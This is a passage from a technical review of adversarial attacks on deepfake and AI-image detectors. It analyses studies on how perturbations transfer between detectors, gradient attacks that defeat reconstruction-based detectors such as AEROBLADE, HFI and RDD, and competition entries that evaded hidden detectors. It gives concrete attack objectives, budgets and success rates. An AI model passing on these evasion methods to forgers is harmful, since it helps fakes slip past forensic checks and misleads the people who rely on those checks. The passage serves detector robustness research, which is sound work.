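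Comparing simple averages could mislead, because pairs with the same backbone may more often share something else that helps transfer. Mamede and colleagues therefore compare only pairs that are alike in every other measured respect. In one such group, for example, the source has ImageNet pretraining and learned from face swaps, while the target has face-recognition pretraining and learned from reenactments. The group has 36 pairs, one for each combination of source and target backbone. The backbones match in six pairs and differ in the other 30. The difference between the average success rates of these two sets estimates the effect of a shared backbone in this setting.

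They repeat this for every possible setting and average the differences:

effect = (1/H) · Σ (average ASR of matching pairs − average ASR of non-matching pairs)

The sum runs over the H settings that contain both kinds of pair. For the backbone, there are 100 combinations of pretraining and training set for the source and target, but H is only 90. In the other ten, the source and target share both pretraining and training set. No two detectors in the study share those and the backbone as well, so a pair with matching backbones would be a single detector attacking itself.

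The 3,540 results are not independent, since each detector appears in 118 of them. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers removed one detector at a time, along with all its pairs, and recorded how much the estimate changed. But they trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs of the same design.

### Which similarities help a perturbation transfer

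The table gives the increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, when the source and target share a property, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training fakes | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
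| Architecture family (CNN or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

All eight effects remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The backbone result supports what Neekhara and colleagues inferred in 2020 from a single pair of competition pipelines. Belonging to the same broad family helps much less than having the same network, so knowing that two detectors are both CNNs or both transformers is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer between them.

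How the factors rank depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a shared backbone matters more than twice as much as any other factor. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data matter most. This pattern held when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set and recalculated.

The AutoAttack column agrees with RAID, where a shared encoder helped far more than shared training images did. RAID's main attack was PGD with the cross-entropy loss and no random transformations, and AutoAttack's first component is an adaptive version of the same method. This ranking doesn't hold in the CW-EOT column, so a developer who assumes from RAID that secret training data offers little protection could be wrong about a different attack.

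Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small local changes, while detectors trained on the same data learn overlapping features. They measured neither gradients nor internal features, so this is a hypothesis. CW-EOT's averaging over small rotations and shifts plausibly removes patterns tied to one network's exact layout and leaves those that depend on what the detector has learned. But CW-EOT also differs from AutoAttack in its loss and stopping rule, and the study doesn't test these differences separately.

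Shared training images aren't enough to make perturbations transfer well. Under CW-EOT, perturbations transferred between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and detectors trained on swaps, reenactments or synthetic faces with average success rates of 24% to 34%. The rate was only 13% to 14% between detectors trained on all four kinds and detectors trained on edited faces, although both were trained on edited faces. The editing detectors scored an AUROC of at least 0.98 on edited faces, often a perfect 1. They may rely on an easy clue that a detector trained on a broader mixture relies on less.

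Mamede and colleagues also tested whether some groups of detectors make better attack sources than others. Under CW-EOT, attacks from face-recognition detectors on ImageNet ones did 6 points better than attacks in the reverse direction, but the confidence interval (−1.3 to 13.2) included zero. They found no clear evidence that attacks transfer better from a detector trained on all four kinds of fake to a specialised one than the other way round. That interval was about 30 points wide under CW-EOT, so a considerable advantage in either direction remains possible. Averages over groups can hide strong asymmetries in individual pairs, such as RAID's pair of Corvi and DRCT-ConvNeXt.

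### Counting an image as lost if any source succeeds

The average over all 59 sources is the success rate an attacker could expect from a source picked at random. It was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. To measure what the whole collection of sources could do, Mamede and colleagues use an oracle, a hypothetical attacker who always knows which version of an image will work. For each fake that the target caught before the attack, the oracle tries the perturbed versions from every eligible source. If the target labels even one of them real, the image counts as lost. With margins as defined earlier, an image is lost if

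min over s, a of m(x_{s,a}) < 0

where m is the target's margin and x_{s,a} is the version that attack a computed on source s.

The self-excluding oracle may use every detector except the target. The strict oracle also excludes any source that shares the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's training fakes. This leaves 30 sources for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for one trained on all four. With two attacks per source, the strict oracle chooses from 60 or 80 versions of each image. The figures below are averages over the 60 targets.

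| Measure | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over sources | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Adding AutoAttack to CW-EOT raises the strict oracle's result by less than two points. AutoAttack depends heavily on sources whose backbone matches the target's, and its own result drops by 62 points when the strict rules exclude them.

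The oracle can far exceed the average even when every source is weak. If 30 sources each fool the target on a different 2% of the fakes, the oracle reaches 60% while the average is only 2%. If they all succeed on the same 2%, the oracle is also 2%. The high oracle results therefore show that different sources succeed on different images, and a target that resists most sources may still be vulnerable to another.

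An attacker without feedback could not achieve the oracle's rate, because they would have up to 80 versions of a fake and no way to tell which of them the target will accept. Submitting them to find out turns a pure transfer attack into one that queries the target. Such an attacker would reach the oracle's rate by trying every version if necessary. Someone allowed only a few attempts would end up between the average and the oracle, depending on how well they choose. Mamede and colleagues therefore call the oracle results upper bounds, not expected performance.

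They are upper bounds only for these sources, attacks and budget. An attacker might do better by training other detectors, or by computing one perturbation against several sources at once, as Eddoubi and colleagues did.

The oracle may also overstate the effect of the perturbations themselves. With 60 or more attempts, almost any small change might let a fake just above the threshold pass. Many fakes in this study were probably borderline, because the detectors' average AUROC was only 0.753 on the full mixture of manipulations. The study has no control that runs the oracle on 60 copies of each fake with random noise, which would show how much of the 64.48% comes from repeated attempts alone.

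### Why the two averages differ so much

The January study's three attacks had an average success rate of 68.7% against different detectors on FaceForensics++. The September study's averages were 7.21% and 19.52%. The attack budgets differ by one colour level, which is unlikely to matter much. Neither team ran the other's attacks, so the following explanations are inferred from the published figures.

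The studies' different definitions of success explain little of the gap between their results. Mamede and colleagues cite Serrano and colleagues as a precedent for leaving out images the detector misclassified before the attack, although the January formula includes them. As estimated above, leaving them out would lower the January PGD rate on FaceForensics++ by only a point or two. Even if the detectors had been guessing before the attack and had misclassified half of all images, PGD would have flipped about 80% of the rest.

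The two studies also attack different images. Mamede and colleagues perturb only fakes, while Serrano and colleagues appear to perturb real faces as well, which probably makes the January result more impressive. Diao and colleagues reported FPBA's success on fakes and real images separately and found that a rate near 50% often meant that most fakes passed as real while few photographs changed label. On FreqNet, a frequency-based detector, the attack flipped 88.4% of fakes but only 5.8% of real images. On the CLIP-based detector UnivFD, it flipped 1.7% of fakes and 31.5% of real images. An overall rate of 89.8% on a balanced set requires at least 79.6% of each kind to be misclassified.

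Similarity between the detectors explains much more. In Mamede and colleagues' terms, every pair in the January study shares a backbone, a training set and probably its pretraining. Of the 3,540 pairs in the September study, about 15% share a backbone, 19% share a training set and 49% share pretraining, but no pair shares all three. The measured effects allow a rough estimate of the score for a pair that does. The CW-EOT average is 19.52%, and adding the part of each effect that it doesn't already include gives about 57%. The same calculation for AutoAttack gives about 34%.

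By this estimate, similarity would account for 38 of the 70 points between CW-EOT's average and the January result for PGD. The calculation assumes that the three effects add up, but they might reinforce one another, and two detectors that share everything except a few added parts could be even more alike than the estimate implies. The September data can't be used to test this because no two of its detectors match in all three properties.

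The attacks' stopping rules may account for some of the remainder. The PGD attack of Serrano and colleagues takes all four steps, even if the source's label flips after the first. CW-EOT stops changing an image once its margin on the source is below −1 in the transformed copies, so a target that differs even slightly may still classify the image as fake. Yet CW-EOT transferred better than AutoAttack, whose main component keeps working to raise the loss, so stopping early can't be the main reason for weak transfer in the September study. Mamede and colleagues don't report the final margins or the size of the perturbations, which would help settle the question.

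Because of the stopping rule, some images may never have been perturbed. The attacks on each source covered all 2,000 fakes, including those the source already labelled real. For a fake with a margin well below −1, the CW-EOT loss is zero from the start, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. AutoAttack's standard code also skips images that the classifier already gets wrong. If the target detects such a fake, the result counts as a failed transfer even though there was no perturbation to transfer.

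This could be common, since most of the sources had learned only one of the four kinds of fake. If a third of the images went unperturbed, a CW-EOT average of 19.52% over all images would mean about 29% over the perturbed ones. Unperturbed images might also explain part of the benefit of shared training data, because detectors with the same training tend to catch the same fakes. Mamede and colleagues have released all 240,000 attacked images, so anyone could count the unperturbed ones by comparing them with the originals. Training each of the 60 detectors a second time and running the January study's PGD on them would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the attack.

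## Detectors that compare an image with its reconstruction

The face detectors in the 2026 studies learned from labelled examples. Reconstruction-based detectors instead test how well an image generator can rebuild a picture. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, are latent diffusion models. They first produce a small array of numbers called a latent, which a network called the decoder turns into a picture. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, compresses a picture into a latent.

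To test a picture x, the detector passes it through the encoder E and the decoder D, then measures the distance d between the picture and the result:

e(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

If a generator's decoder produced an image, some latent decodes to exactly that image, and the encoder usually finds a latent close to it. A small reconstruction error therefore suggests that this generator, or one with a similar autoencoder, made the image. A photograph usually has no such latent and loses fine detail when reconstructed.

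### AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, use this error almost unchanged. They measure distance with LPIPS, preferably using the second layer of its network, and keep the smallest error from several autoencoders. Average precision, another measure that needs no threshold and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was between 0.978 and 0.999 on seven generators. Three of the generators were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder rebuilt their images well enough for AEROBLADE to detect them almost perfectly.

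AEROBLADE has trouble with photographs that have plain backgrounds, because any autoencoder can rebuild a plain area. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, subtract the error on a slightly blurred copy F(x):

HFI(x) = e(x) − e(F(x))

Blurring hardly changes a plain background, so the background's contribution mostly cancels, leaving mainly the error from fine detail. With the same autoencoder, the average AUROC over eight generators rose from 0.928 for AEROBLADE to 0.959.

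RDD, from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, also turns the picture by 90 degrees, written R(x):

S_image(x) = HFI(x) − 0.5 · HFI(R(x))

Rotating a fake makes it noticeably harder to reconstruct, while rotating a photograph has less effect, so the subtraction lowers the scores of fakes most. RDD multiplies the difference by the square of a second score, S_latent. To compute S_latent, the detector adds a little noise to the latent, measures the generator's diffusion model's error in predicting that noise, and compares it with the error for a rotated latent. S_latent tends to be low for images unlike those the diffusion model was trained on, and it helps detect fakes from generators that have no such autoencoder. On bedroom images made mostly by GANs, AEROBLADE had an AUROC of 0.476, and the full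 RDD score had an AUROC of 0.940.

All three detectors reverse the usual order of scores: a low score means fake, and their AUROC figures take this into account.

### Why the lack of training doesn't stop PGD

PGD normally increases a loss computed from a label and a logit. These detectors have no trained output layer and often no fixed threshold, so an attacker might seem to have nothing to differentiate. But anyone who uses AEROBLADE to label pictures has to choose a threshold τ, and the quantity

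z = τ − e(x)

then works like a logit, positive for fakes and negative for photographs. Its gradient is −∇e(x), so the attacker doesn't even need to know τ. The encoder, the decoder and LPIPS are all neural networks, and backpropagation works through each of them.

An attacker who made a fake with an open model already has that model's autoencoder. If the detector reconstructs images with the same autoencoder, the attacker has white-box access to the detector's key component. If the detector uses a different one, it may miss the fake even without an attack.

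Diao and colleagues had earlier fooled AEROBLADE without using an autoencoder, by computing perturbations with a budget of 8/255 on an ordinary CNN-based detector. PGD lowered AEROBLADE's average precision on Stable Diffusion images from 80.0% to 46.9%, and their own attack, FPBA, lowered it to 43.1%.

### The latent and pixel objectives

In August 2026, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked the reconstruction error directly. A fake passes as real when its error is high enough, so the obvious objective is to maximise the error of the perturbed picture:

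L_pixel = LPIPS( x + δ, D(E(x + δ)) )

The perturbation δ affects this distance in two ways, by changing the picture and by changing its reconstruction. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇L_pixel = g₁ + J_Eᵀ J_Dᵀ g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of LPIPS with respect to the picture and the reconstruction, and J_E and J_D are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and decoder. Backpropagation computes the second term by going from LPIPS through the decoder and then the encoder to the pixels.

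The other objective uses only the encoder and maximises how far the latent moves:

L_latent = ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂

If v is the change in the latent, the gradient is J_Eᵀv / ‖v‖. When δ is zero, v is also zero and the gradient is undefined, so the attack has to start from a random δ.

Neither objective includes a label, a threshold or the blurred and rotated copies that HFI and RDD use. L_pixel is essentially AEROBLADE's score, but it covers only one term of the HFI and RDD scores.

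The two objectives can lead to different attacks. Suppose an autoencoder stores only the average of two neighbouring grey pixels and rebuilds both from that average. It reconstructs a fake with values of 100 and 100 exactly. If each pixel can change by at most 3 levels, optimizing L_pixel would give 103 and 97, whose average is still 100, so each rebuilt pixel is off by 3. This change has no effect on L_latent because the latent hasn't moved. Optimizing L_latent would give 103 and 103, which moves the latent as far as possible but is still reconstructed exactly. In a real autoencoder, a large shift in the latent usually does increase the reconstruction error, but L_latent is still a less direct measure of the attacker's goal.

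An earlier form of the latent objective appeared in work on protecting photographs from AI editing. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) used PGD to push a photograph's latent towards that of another image, such as a plain grey one. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) found that such attacks can change the latent ten times as much as the pixels.

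### Results at budgets from 1/255 to 10/255

Demchenko and colleagues used 300 fakes from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, and 100 photographs, all at 512 by 512 pixels, and perturbed only the fakes. PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, which is enough to move a colour value across its whole permitted range. The detectors used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, separately and together. For RDD, the main tests used only S_image.

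Detection generally became unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.5 or below, at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. L_pixel was considerably more effective than L_latent. RDD was the most robust of the three detectors, followed by HFI and then AEROBLADE. With 100 photographs and presumably 100 fakes per generator, an AUROC near 0.5 has an uncertainty of about ±0.08, so the ranking of the detectors is less certain than the overall decline.

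AEROBLADE's AUROC kept falling as the budget grew. Under L_latent, however, the AUROC of HFI with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder levelled off at about 0.4 after a budget of 4/255 and then rose slightly, and RDD showed a similar pattern. This may be because both scores subtract one reconstruction error from another. If a larger perturbation also makes the blurred copy harder to rebuild, both errors rise and their difference changes little. An attack that directly maximised the HFI or RDD score might not level off, but the study didn't include one.

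Fooling these detectors took a larger perturbation than fooling some trained ones. Carlini and Farid reduced a trained detector's AUROC to 0.0005 with a budget of 1/255. Their attack optimised the target's own output, whereas the attack on these detectors did so only for AEROBLADE.

The perturbations are small, but Demchenko and colleagues' claim that they are imperceptible is more convincing for L_latent than for L_pixel. In a test on Midjourney images at 3/255, SSIM was about 0.96 for both attacks, while LPIPS was about 0.24 for L_latent and 0.38 for L_pixel. L_pixel maximises an LPIPS distance, so it probably favours changes to which LPIPS is especially sensitive. LPIPS may therefore be a poor measure of what a person would see, and the study did not test whether people noticed the perturbations.

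### Transfer between autoencoders

An attacker may not know which autoencoder a detector uses. Demchenko and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on each of the three autoencoders and tested them against detectors using each one. The attack remained effective against AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD even when it used only one autoencoder, and L_pixel was again more effective.

When the attacker used the Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux autoencoder to make the perturbation, detectors using the same autoencoder did worst, as expected. But detectors using only Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder tended to keep the highest AUROC whichever autoencoder the attacker used, including Stable Diffusion 2's. This may be because their AUROC was higher before the attack, since the results are averaged over all three sets of fakes and the Flux autoencoder was reliable only on Flux images even then.

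Using several autoencoders should make an attack harder, because the detector calls a picture fake if any one of them reconstructs it with low error. But the combined detector sometimes did worse than its best single autoencoder. Demchenko and colleagues suggest that the newer autoencoders reconstruct most pictures well, so real photographs can also get a low minimum error.

The study doesn't establish why the perturbations transfer. In experiments on forging watermarks, *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that attacks transferred better between models with similar encoders, but similarity didn't fully explain the results. The perturbation may simply add detail that no generator would produce and that any of these autoencoders would reconstruct poorly. Trained classifiers don't have this shared weakness built into their scores, and transfer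 between them depends heavily on what the networks have in common.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether attacks transfer between more varied detection methods. Besides AEROBLADE, it attacked DIRE, which uses a diffusion model to turn a picture into noise and back, and LaRE², which measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to the latent. DIRE and LaRE² both pass their measurements to a trained classifier. When attacks made against one method were tested on another, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% at a budget of 8/255.

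The attack perturbed both real and fake images, and the detectors usually gave every image the same label, which yields 50% accuracy on a balanced set. This helps a forger only if the label is "real", because every fake then passes. When Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled all of it real, whereas a version of DIRE labelled all of it fake.

### How far "inherently" holds

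Demchenko and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in reconstruction-based detection. Part of this argument applies to any detector that treats a low reconstruction error as the sign of a fake. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder compresses the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image into 16,384 numbers, so it can't rebuild every picture accurately. Any picture it rebuilds well has close neighbours that it rebuilds less well, and an attacker can use gradients to find them. The defender can't easily keep the autoencoder secret either, because the method works best with the one that made the fake.

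Besides compression, the encoder, the distance measure and the gap between real and fake images affect how much the reconstruction error can rise within a small budget. The figure of 3/255 to 4/255 is therefore specific to the three detectors in this study, which are closely related. All three used the same layer of LPIPS, and HFI's score is a term in RDD's score.

LPIPS accounts for some of the vulnerability. When Demchenko and colleagues replaced it in the attack with mean squared error, the attack became considerably weaker but still worked on AEROBLADE, and on HFI and RDD except when they used only Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. The detectors kept LPIPS in these tests, so the study doesn't show how well a detector with another distance would resist attack. A robust alternative such as the one proposed in *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) would limit how much a perturbation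 can change the measured distance, but not how much the autoencoder amplifies the perturbation. A simpler distance can also make detection less accurate. With mean squared error, AEROBLADE's average precision on unattacked images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.957 to 0.571.

Jiang and colleagues' results cover detectors beyond this group. With full access and a budget of 8/255, they reduced the accuracy of AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE² to nearly zero. Half the images were real, so for accuracy to fall that low, the attack must also have made photographs easier to reconstruct, which the argument from compression doesn't predict. With a budget of 1/255, AEROBLADE was still about 20% accurate after 100 steps.

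*AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an image twice and identifies its generator from the ratio of the two errors, rather than from a single low error. A perturbation that raises both errors by the same factor would leave that ratio unchanged. An attacker could presumably differentiate the ratio instead, but neither study tested this.

### Countermeasures

One test by Demchenko and colleagues suggests a possible defence, though they didn't develop it. They restored S_latent to RDD and tested it on 100 Midjourney images. At small budgets, S_latent alone had an AUROC close to 0.5. It improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved the fakes away from the distribution the diffusion model learned. The full RDD score therefore resisted L_latent significantly better, but the benefit against L_pixel was much smaller.

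The attack's objective did not include S_latent, but an attacker could add it because the diffusion model is also differentiable. Jiang and colleagues' white-box attack defeated LaRE², which relies on a very similar measurement.

Light JPEG compression (quality 90) also helped slightly by disturbing the perturbation, but stronger compression harmed the detectors more than it weakened the attack.

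Jiang and colleagues tried purification, which adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it. Detection accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. Purification also erased the evidence the detectors need, and AEROBLADE's accuracy on unattacked images dropped to 53.8%.

With adversarial training, LaRE² reached 90.3% accuracy under attack on Flux images but only 23.1% to 38.5% on images from three other generators. DIRE's accuracy stayed at or near zero, but its training did not match the attack well. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues perturbed the reconstruction errors by at most 0.0089 on the 0-to-1 scale instead of perturbing the pixels, while the real attack changed those errors by about 90% of their overall size.

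AEROBLADE has no classifier to train in this way, so a defender would have to harden its autoencoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an autoencoder that withstands some attacks on its encoder, though in image editing rather than detection. A hardened autoencoder would differ from the one that made the fake, so it might reconstruct the fake less well.

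## Competitions in which attacked images met unknown detectors

In most transfer studies so far, the same researchers chose both the source and target detectors. They usually picked from a small set of published detectors, many of which share backbones or training data, and they could test the attack on the targets while still adjusting it. Researchers tend to keep the settings that worked on a target, so the target can influence the attack even if its gradients are not used. In a competition, the organisers choose the targets and can keep them hidden, and entrants submit finished images without seeing how those targets respond.

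### The 2025 challenge at ACM Multimedia

IPLAB, a laboratory at the University of Catania, ran a challenge called AADD-2025 for the ACM Multimedia conference. Thirteen teams made the final ranking. They had to alter 1,403 fake images so that four detectors would label them real. About half of the images were high quality, and the organisers had shrunk and compressed the rest to imitate images posted on social media.

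Teams received two of the detectors, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both CNNs. The organisers kept the other two for scoring, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a DenseNet-121 that takes the image's DCT amplitudes (the strengths of its frequency components) as input instead of its colour values.

Each time an altered image passed as real on one of the four detectors, the team earned that image's SSIM, its similarity to the original:

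score = Σ_C Σₖ SSIM(xₖ, x′ₖ) · [C labels x′ₖ real]

Here xₖ is an original image, x′ₖ is its altered version, C runs over the four detectors, and the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The highest possible score was 5,612, and the top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679. A team could have earned up to 2,806 points, enough to win, by fooling only the two released detectors and neither of the hidden ones.

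The second- and third-placed teams published their results for each detector. In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), who came second, combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the fake. When merging gradients from several sources, they also kept part of what a plain average would cancel. In *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), who came third, computed perturbations against the two released detectors and two they trained themselves. The table gives the share of fakes that passed as real. Seo and colleagues ran all their attacks with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

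| Attack | ResNet-50 (released) | DenseNet-121 (released) | ViT-B/16 (hidden) | DenseNet-121-DCT (hidden) | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.5% | 60.4% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.93 |
| PGD with momentum | 88.0% | 93.9% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| MIG-COW, two sources | 100% | 99.9% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 0.91 |
| MIG-COW, as submitted | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 0.92 |
| Team RoMa | 98.6% | 98.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.93 |

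The hidden detectors added very little to either team's score. Göller and colleagues earned 2,589 points from the released detectors and only 90 from the two hidden ones.

PGD's success rate of under 61% with full access is surprisingly low, since other studies reached nearly 100% with smaller budgets. The steps in MIG-COW add up to exactly the budget. If Seo and colleagues ran PGD the same way, any colour value whose gradient changed sign during the attack fell short of the limit. Momentum makes such changes rarer, which would explain why it helped so much. The PGD row may therefore understate what a better-configured attack would have achieved on the hidden detectors too.

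The scoring rule also discouraged teams from using stronger perturbations to fool the hidden detectors. Suppose an altered image has an SSIM of 0.95 and fools only the two released detectors, which earns 1.9 points. A stronger perturbation that lowers the SSIM to 0.85 has to fool an average of 2.24 detectors to earn as much, so besides the two released detectors, it must fool each hidden one about 12% of the time. Göller and colleagues used stronger perturbations only on the high-quality images, where the average SSIM was 0.87, compared with almost 1 for the others. These perturbations fooled the hidden detectors 73 times in 1,386 attempts, which probably gained the team fewer points than it lost from the lower SSIM.

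### A source with the same architecture did not help

Both teams guessed that the hidden detectors might include a vision transformer and added a ViT-B/16 to their sources. Göller and colleagues still fooled the hidden ViT on only 45 of the 1,403 images, and MIG-COW did better on it without the extra source (3.5%) than with it (1.5%). These low rates are surprising because Mamede and colleagues found that a shared backbone raised AutoAttack's success by 22 percentage points.

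Seo and colleagues took their ViT from a public collection and didn't train it on the challenge's images. It recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes, while the hidden ViT recognised nearly all of them. Seo and colleagues conclude that a source has to behave like the target, and that sharing its architecture isn't enough. The submitted attack's results fit this conclusion, but adding the ViT as a source slightly raised the average success of PGD and PGD with momentum on the hidden detectors, so a weak source doesn't always do harm.

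Göller and colleagues trained their own ViT on the challenge's fakes and one set of real faces. The organisers had also used a second set, which Göller and colleagues suggest is one reason for the poor transfer. Mamede and colleagues' detectors came from a single research team, so detectors with the same backbone probably had more in common than two ViTs trained by separate teams.

### The winning attack changed more than pixels

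*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning team's attack, which changes an image's Stable Diffusion latent instead of running PGD on its pixels. The attack converts each fake into a latent and runs the generator's denoising process part of the way backwards. It then adjusts the latent by gradient steps until the resulting picture fools the source detectors. When images made against ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, the attack succeeded on every image, with an SSIM of 0.78. Ordinary pixel attacks succeeded on 15% at 8/255, with an SSIM of 0.79, and on 43% at 16/255.

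Pei and colleagues don't report separate results for the hidden detectors, but the published figures allow an estimate. The organisers' overview, *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025), gives the SSIM of the top three entries as 0.74 to 0.93. The second and third teams averaged 0.92 and 0.93, so 0.74 is presumably the winner's average. At that SSIM, the winner's 2,740 points require about 3,700 successes. At most 2,806 of these can have come from the released detectors, which leaves at least about 900 from the hidden ones, or about a third of the attempts on them.

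If this estimate is right, it supports the organisers' conclusion that attacks on latents outperformed attacks on pixels. It also means the winner transferred far better than the other two but changed the image more, and that the scoring rule made the three look almost equal. Battiato and colleagues also credit MIG-COW with superior transfer "even against Vision Transformers", which is hard to reconcile with its 1.5% on the hidden ViT.

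### MS-GAGA and feedback from the target

In *MS-GAGA*, Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the challenge's images and its two released detectors in a separate experiment. They treated one detector as the target and computed perturbations on the other, together with two further CNNs. Their method makes two altered versions of each fake, each with a different variant of PGD, and keeps the better one.

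The first variant, MNTD-PGD, adds four techniques to PGD. Momentum and random resizing were also used in earlier attacks. Nesterov's method computes the gradient at the point momentum would move the image to, instead of at its current position. Blurring the gradient makes the perturbation depend less on exact pixel positions. The loss penalizes lowering the SSIM and gives more weight to sources that are harder to fool. The attack also searches for the smallest budget that succeeds.

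The second variant, SG-PGD, concentrates the change on the pixels that matter most. Its update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ⊙ M

where M is a saliency map, the absolute size of the gradient at each colour value of the original image. Unlike ordinary PGD, this variant barely moves values that have little effect on the loss. At the first step, multiplying the gradient's sign by its size simply gives the gradient back, so SG-PGD starts out as gradient ascent without the sign function.

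The selection stage scores both versions with the challenge's formula, SSIM multiplied by success on the target, and keeps the higher-scoring one. This requires the target's label for each version, so MS-GAGA is not a pure transfer attack. An entrant in the challenge could not have used the hidden detectors this way.

| Version | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on DenseNet-121 | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
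| MNTD-PGD alone | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.68 |
| SG-PGD alone | 43.8% | 35.1% | 0.82 |
| MS-GAGA with selection | 99.6% | 98.8% | 0.69 |

Choosing between the two versions added little more than a percentage point to the success rate of MNTD-PGD. Ho and colleagues don't specify whether they judged success on the source detectors or the target, so feedback may have mattered more in the search for the smallest successful budget. They also changed the images' contrast and brightness and added noise, which they describe as key to reaching 99%. The result therefore doesn't reflect the perturbation alone, and the images had a much lower SSIM than the entries of Seo and Göller.

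Several of the same researchers later tested MS-GAGA without feedback. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on three CNNs with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. MS-GAGA fooled at least one of the CNNs on nearly all the images, but it fooled the transformers on only 3.0% to 6.1%. The PGD component of AutoAttack fooled the transformers on 13.1% to 19.6% but distorted the images more, with an SSIM of about 0.6 compared with almost 0.8 for MS-GAGA. Because the new test both removed the feedback and replaced CNN targets with transformers, we can't tell from it which change did more to reduce MS-GAGA's success. The change of architecture is the more likely cause, since the selection stage had added little.

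### An ImageCLEF 2026 entry against 12 known detectors

ImageCLEF, a yearly evaluation campaign for image analysis, held a two-stage deepfake competition in 2026. Teams first submitted fake faces, then built detectors to catch one another's fakes. The organisers also tested the fakes on their own detectors. A fake's score depended on its quality and its evasion rate, which was how often detectors labelled it real. The participants' detectors counted for 70% of the evasion score and the organisers' detectors for 30%.

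*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a submission of 1,002 generated faces. Each face had a PGD perturbation of at most 2/255, computed against 12 detectors at once. The attack lowers a weighted sum of the 12 logits, using momentum, random resizing and simulated JPEG compression. If a detector still classifies an image as fake, the attack increases that detector's weight. A second run can start from the first run's perturbation. Kim and colleagues set aside five groups of detectors to check transfer before submitting.

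| Detectors | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| 12 used in the attack | 83.4% to 100% |
| Five held-out groups | 89.1% to 100% |
| Organisers' detectors | 90% |
| Other participants' detectors | 57.6% |

### Why the held-out test overstated transfer

Based on the held-out results, the team would have expected at least 89% on unfamiliar detectors. This was about right for the organisers' detectors but more than 30 points too high for the participants'. Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisers' detectors belonged to the same architectural families as their 12 sources, while the participants' were less familiar.

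The same explanation applies to their own held-out test. Two of the five groups, UCF and RECCE, share a backbone with Xception, as they did in Serrano and colleagues' study, and Xception was one of the 12 sources. UCF may not have been fully held out, because Kim and colleagues say their adjustments for difficult cases, including the second run, recovered 31 images for UCF and F3Net, another of the sources.

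The test also lacked a control, since Kim and colleagues don't report how often the held-out detectors labelled the same faces real before the perturbation. UCF and RECCE are designed to find altered faces, so they might well have missed many wholly generated ones without any attack. For at least one of the sources, however, PGD clearly made the difference. Ordinary processing such as JPEG compression had evaded a transformer-based detector 8% of the time, and PGD raised this to 96.9%.

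The team had a similar experience in the competition's audio track, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection and a Cross-Track Analysis* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026). They built six detectors to test their fake speech and help pick the best recordings. These recordings evaded the organisers' detectors 38.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for an earlier set not selected this way. The earlier set had added reverberation, which may explain some of the difference, but success against the team's own detectors was evidently a poor guide to the official result.

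### Was the entry typical?

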